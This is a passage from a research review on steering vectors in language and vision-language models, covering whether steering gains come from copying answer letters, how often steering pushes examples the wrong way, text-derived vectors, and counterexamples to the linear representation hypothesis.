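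The choice of medoids matters much more, and the medoids may work by copying answers. If the training answers are option letters, a δ mostly represents "A instead of B" or "B instead of A". Averaging the two would cancel them out, which would explain why a single average vector doesn't help. Steering with the δ of a similar question would push the model toward that question's letter, which would help whenever similar questions tend to have the same correct letter.

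Two results fit the copying explanation. First, on the validation questions, using only the single nearest medoid raised accuracy on spatial relations from 79% to 98%, and using 64 clusters per task raised it to 100%. Better use of the image is unlikely to make LLaVA-v1.5 answer every question correctly. Second, Chen and colleagues built a version without answers, from the difference between an instruction to use the image and an instruction to ignore it, and this lowered average accuracy from 47% to 22%. They tried only one pair of instructions, so another pair might work better. A direct test of the copying explanation would be to skip steering and give each question the answer letter of its nearest training example.

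### Examples that steering pushes the wrong way

Steering can improve the average result while making many examples worse. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened in the text-only Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour. The study compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the vectors. Steering increased the desired behaviour on average with all seven, but it pushed 29% to 43% of examples the wrong way, depending on the prompts. For individual sets of questions, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

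"The wrong way" means that the score of the desired answer fell relative to the other answer. The model's choice may not have changed, and some shifts may be tiny. Still, a vector unrelated to the behaviour would push about half of the examples the wrong way, so the worst vectors were no more reliable than an unrelated one.

Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is how closely the activation differences between the two answers in individual examples agree with their average. If half of the examples have the difference (1, 0.2) and the other half (−1, 0.2), the average is (0, 0.2). The larger component cancels out, so adding the average leaves out most of what distinguishes the two answers in any single example.

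The other measurement is how well the two groups of states separate along the steering direction:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average positions along the direction, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. A d′ of 4 means the averages are four standard deviations apart, so the groups hardly overlap. Steering had larger effects on behaviours with a higher d′ and pushed fewer of their examples the wrong way.

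Separation along the steering direction helps predict which behaviours steering can change, at least when the layer stays the same (layer 13 here). Both measurements need only the training examples, so they are easy to apply to VLMs. They may not predict everything, because adding v moves every state by the same amount, and whether that helps or hurts a particular example depends on how the later layers respond, which neither measurement covers.

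Cosine similarities between vectors from different types of prompt were as low as 0.07, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average. Finding one direction that works therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

### Directions computed from text alone

Steering vectors computed from text alone can improve a VLM's answers about images. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gan, Fu and colleagues computed vectors for concepts such as counting and spatial relations in text-only language models, then added them to the hidden states of VLMs built on the same language models. The most effective method computed each vector as the difference between the mean hidden state of words that express the concept and the mean hidden state of other words.

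This raised accuracy on CV-Bench by up to 7.3 points for spatial relations and 3.3 points for counting. On counting questions from CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple objects, the gain was up to 34.2 points. The smaller gains need a careful control because a random vector can also raise accuracy, as it did by 2.1 points when Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-v1.5 on counting.

Gan and colleagues conclude that text and images share representations in these models, which is plausible because the models started out as language models. But a counting vector might also make the model more likely to answer with a number, or shift its answers toward numbers that are common in the test. Steering the model on the same questions with the images blanked out or swapped would help distinguish between these explanations. If the vector helps the model count, most of the gain should disappear without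 the right image.

Rajaram and colleagues and de Senneville and colleagues also took directions from text, using the model's output or input vectors for two words, but these directions did little to change what a model sees. Gan and colleagues instead used hidden states from inside the model, and they tried to improve a general skill rather than replace one object or colour with another.

Successful steering also may not reveal what a direction represents. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this for 950 concepts in the text-only Gemma-2-2B. If a steering vector represents a concept, a sparse autoencoder should break the vector down into features for that concept. The right features were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. The choice of autoencoder may partly explain this result, because it was trained on whole hidden states and a steering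 vector is a difference between states.

### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the idea behind most steering, that a direction in the hidden states stands for one concept. If this idea is right, adding more of a vector should produce more of its concept, and adding two vectors should produce both concepts.

In text-only language models, Hewitt found counterexamples to both predictions. A single vector v steered the model toward four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors, v₁ and v₂, each steered the model toward a different task, but v₁ + v₂ steered it toward an unrelated third task.

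This is possible because the layers after the edit are not linear. Let x be the amount of v in the hidden state, and let relu(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A small network can then compute

relu(x − 1) − 2·relu(x − 2) + relu(x − 3)

This is 0 when x is 1, rises to 1 when x is 2, and is 0 again from 3 upward, so it is active only for medium amounts of v. Several such units with different thresholds could trigger different behaviours. Similarly, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 when one amount is 1 and the other is 0, but 1 when both are 1, so it could trigger a behaviour that neither vector produces alone.

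Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them until they had the desired effects. With thousands of numbers to adjust, this method could exploit quirks of the network that have nothing to do with how it normally represents concepts. A difference of means comes from states that real inputs produce, so it may be less likely to rely on such quirks.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and disagrees that averages are more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. Averages of high-dimensional states are odd too, and the vectors found by gradient descent tend to steer better with fewer side effects. Hewitt asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may really be linear.

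An edit could be called natural if the edited state resembles states that ordinary inputs produce. This definition would cover the edit's strength as well as its direction. For example, adding the raw difference between "left" and "right" ten times moves a typical "left" state far beyond the "right" states, even though the direction comes from averages. Hewitt's counterexamples are therefore most worrying for strong edits, such as the spatial IDs that Kang and colleagues scaled to five times the length of a word's state.

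A fixed direction could still behave linearly within the ordinary range, and researchers can test this for visual grounding. They could take the vector for the mark that Song and colleagues found on the object a question refers to, add it at many strengths, starting well below its usual size, and record every change in the answer. If the mark is linear in that range, increasing the strength should make the model steadily more likely to treat the object as the one in question, without changing the colour or position it reports for the object. Researchers could then add the mark together with a vector for "red" and check whether the model describes the chosen object as red.
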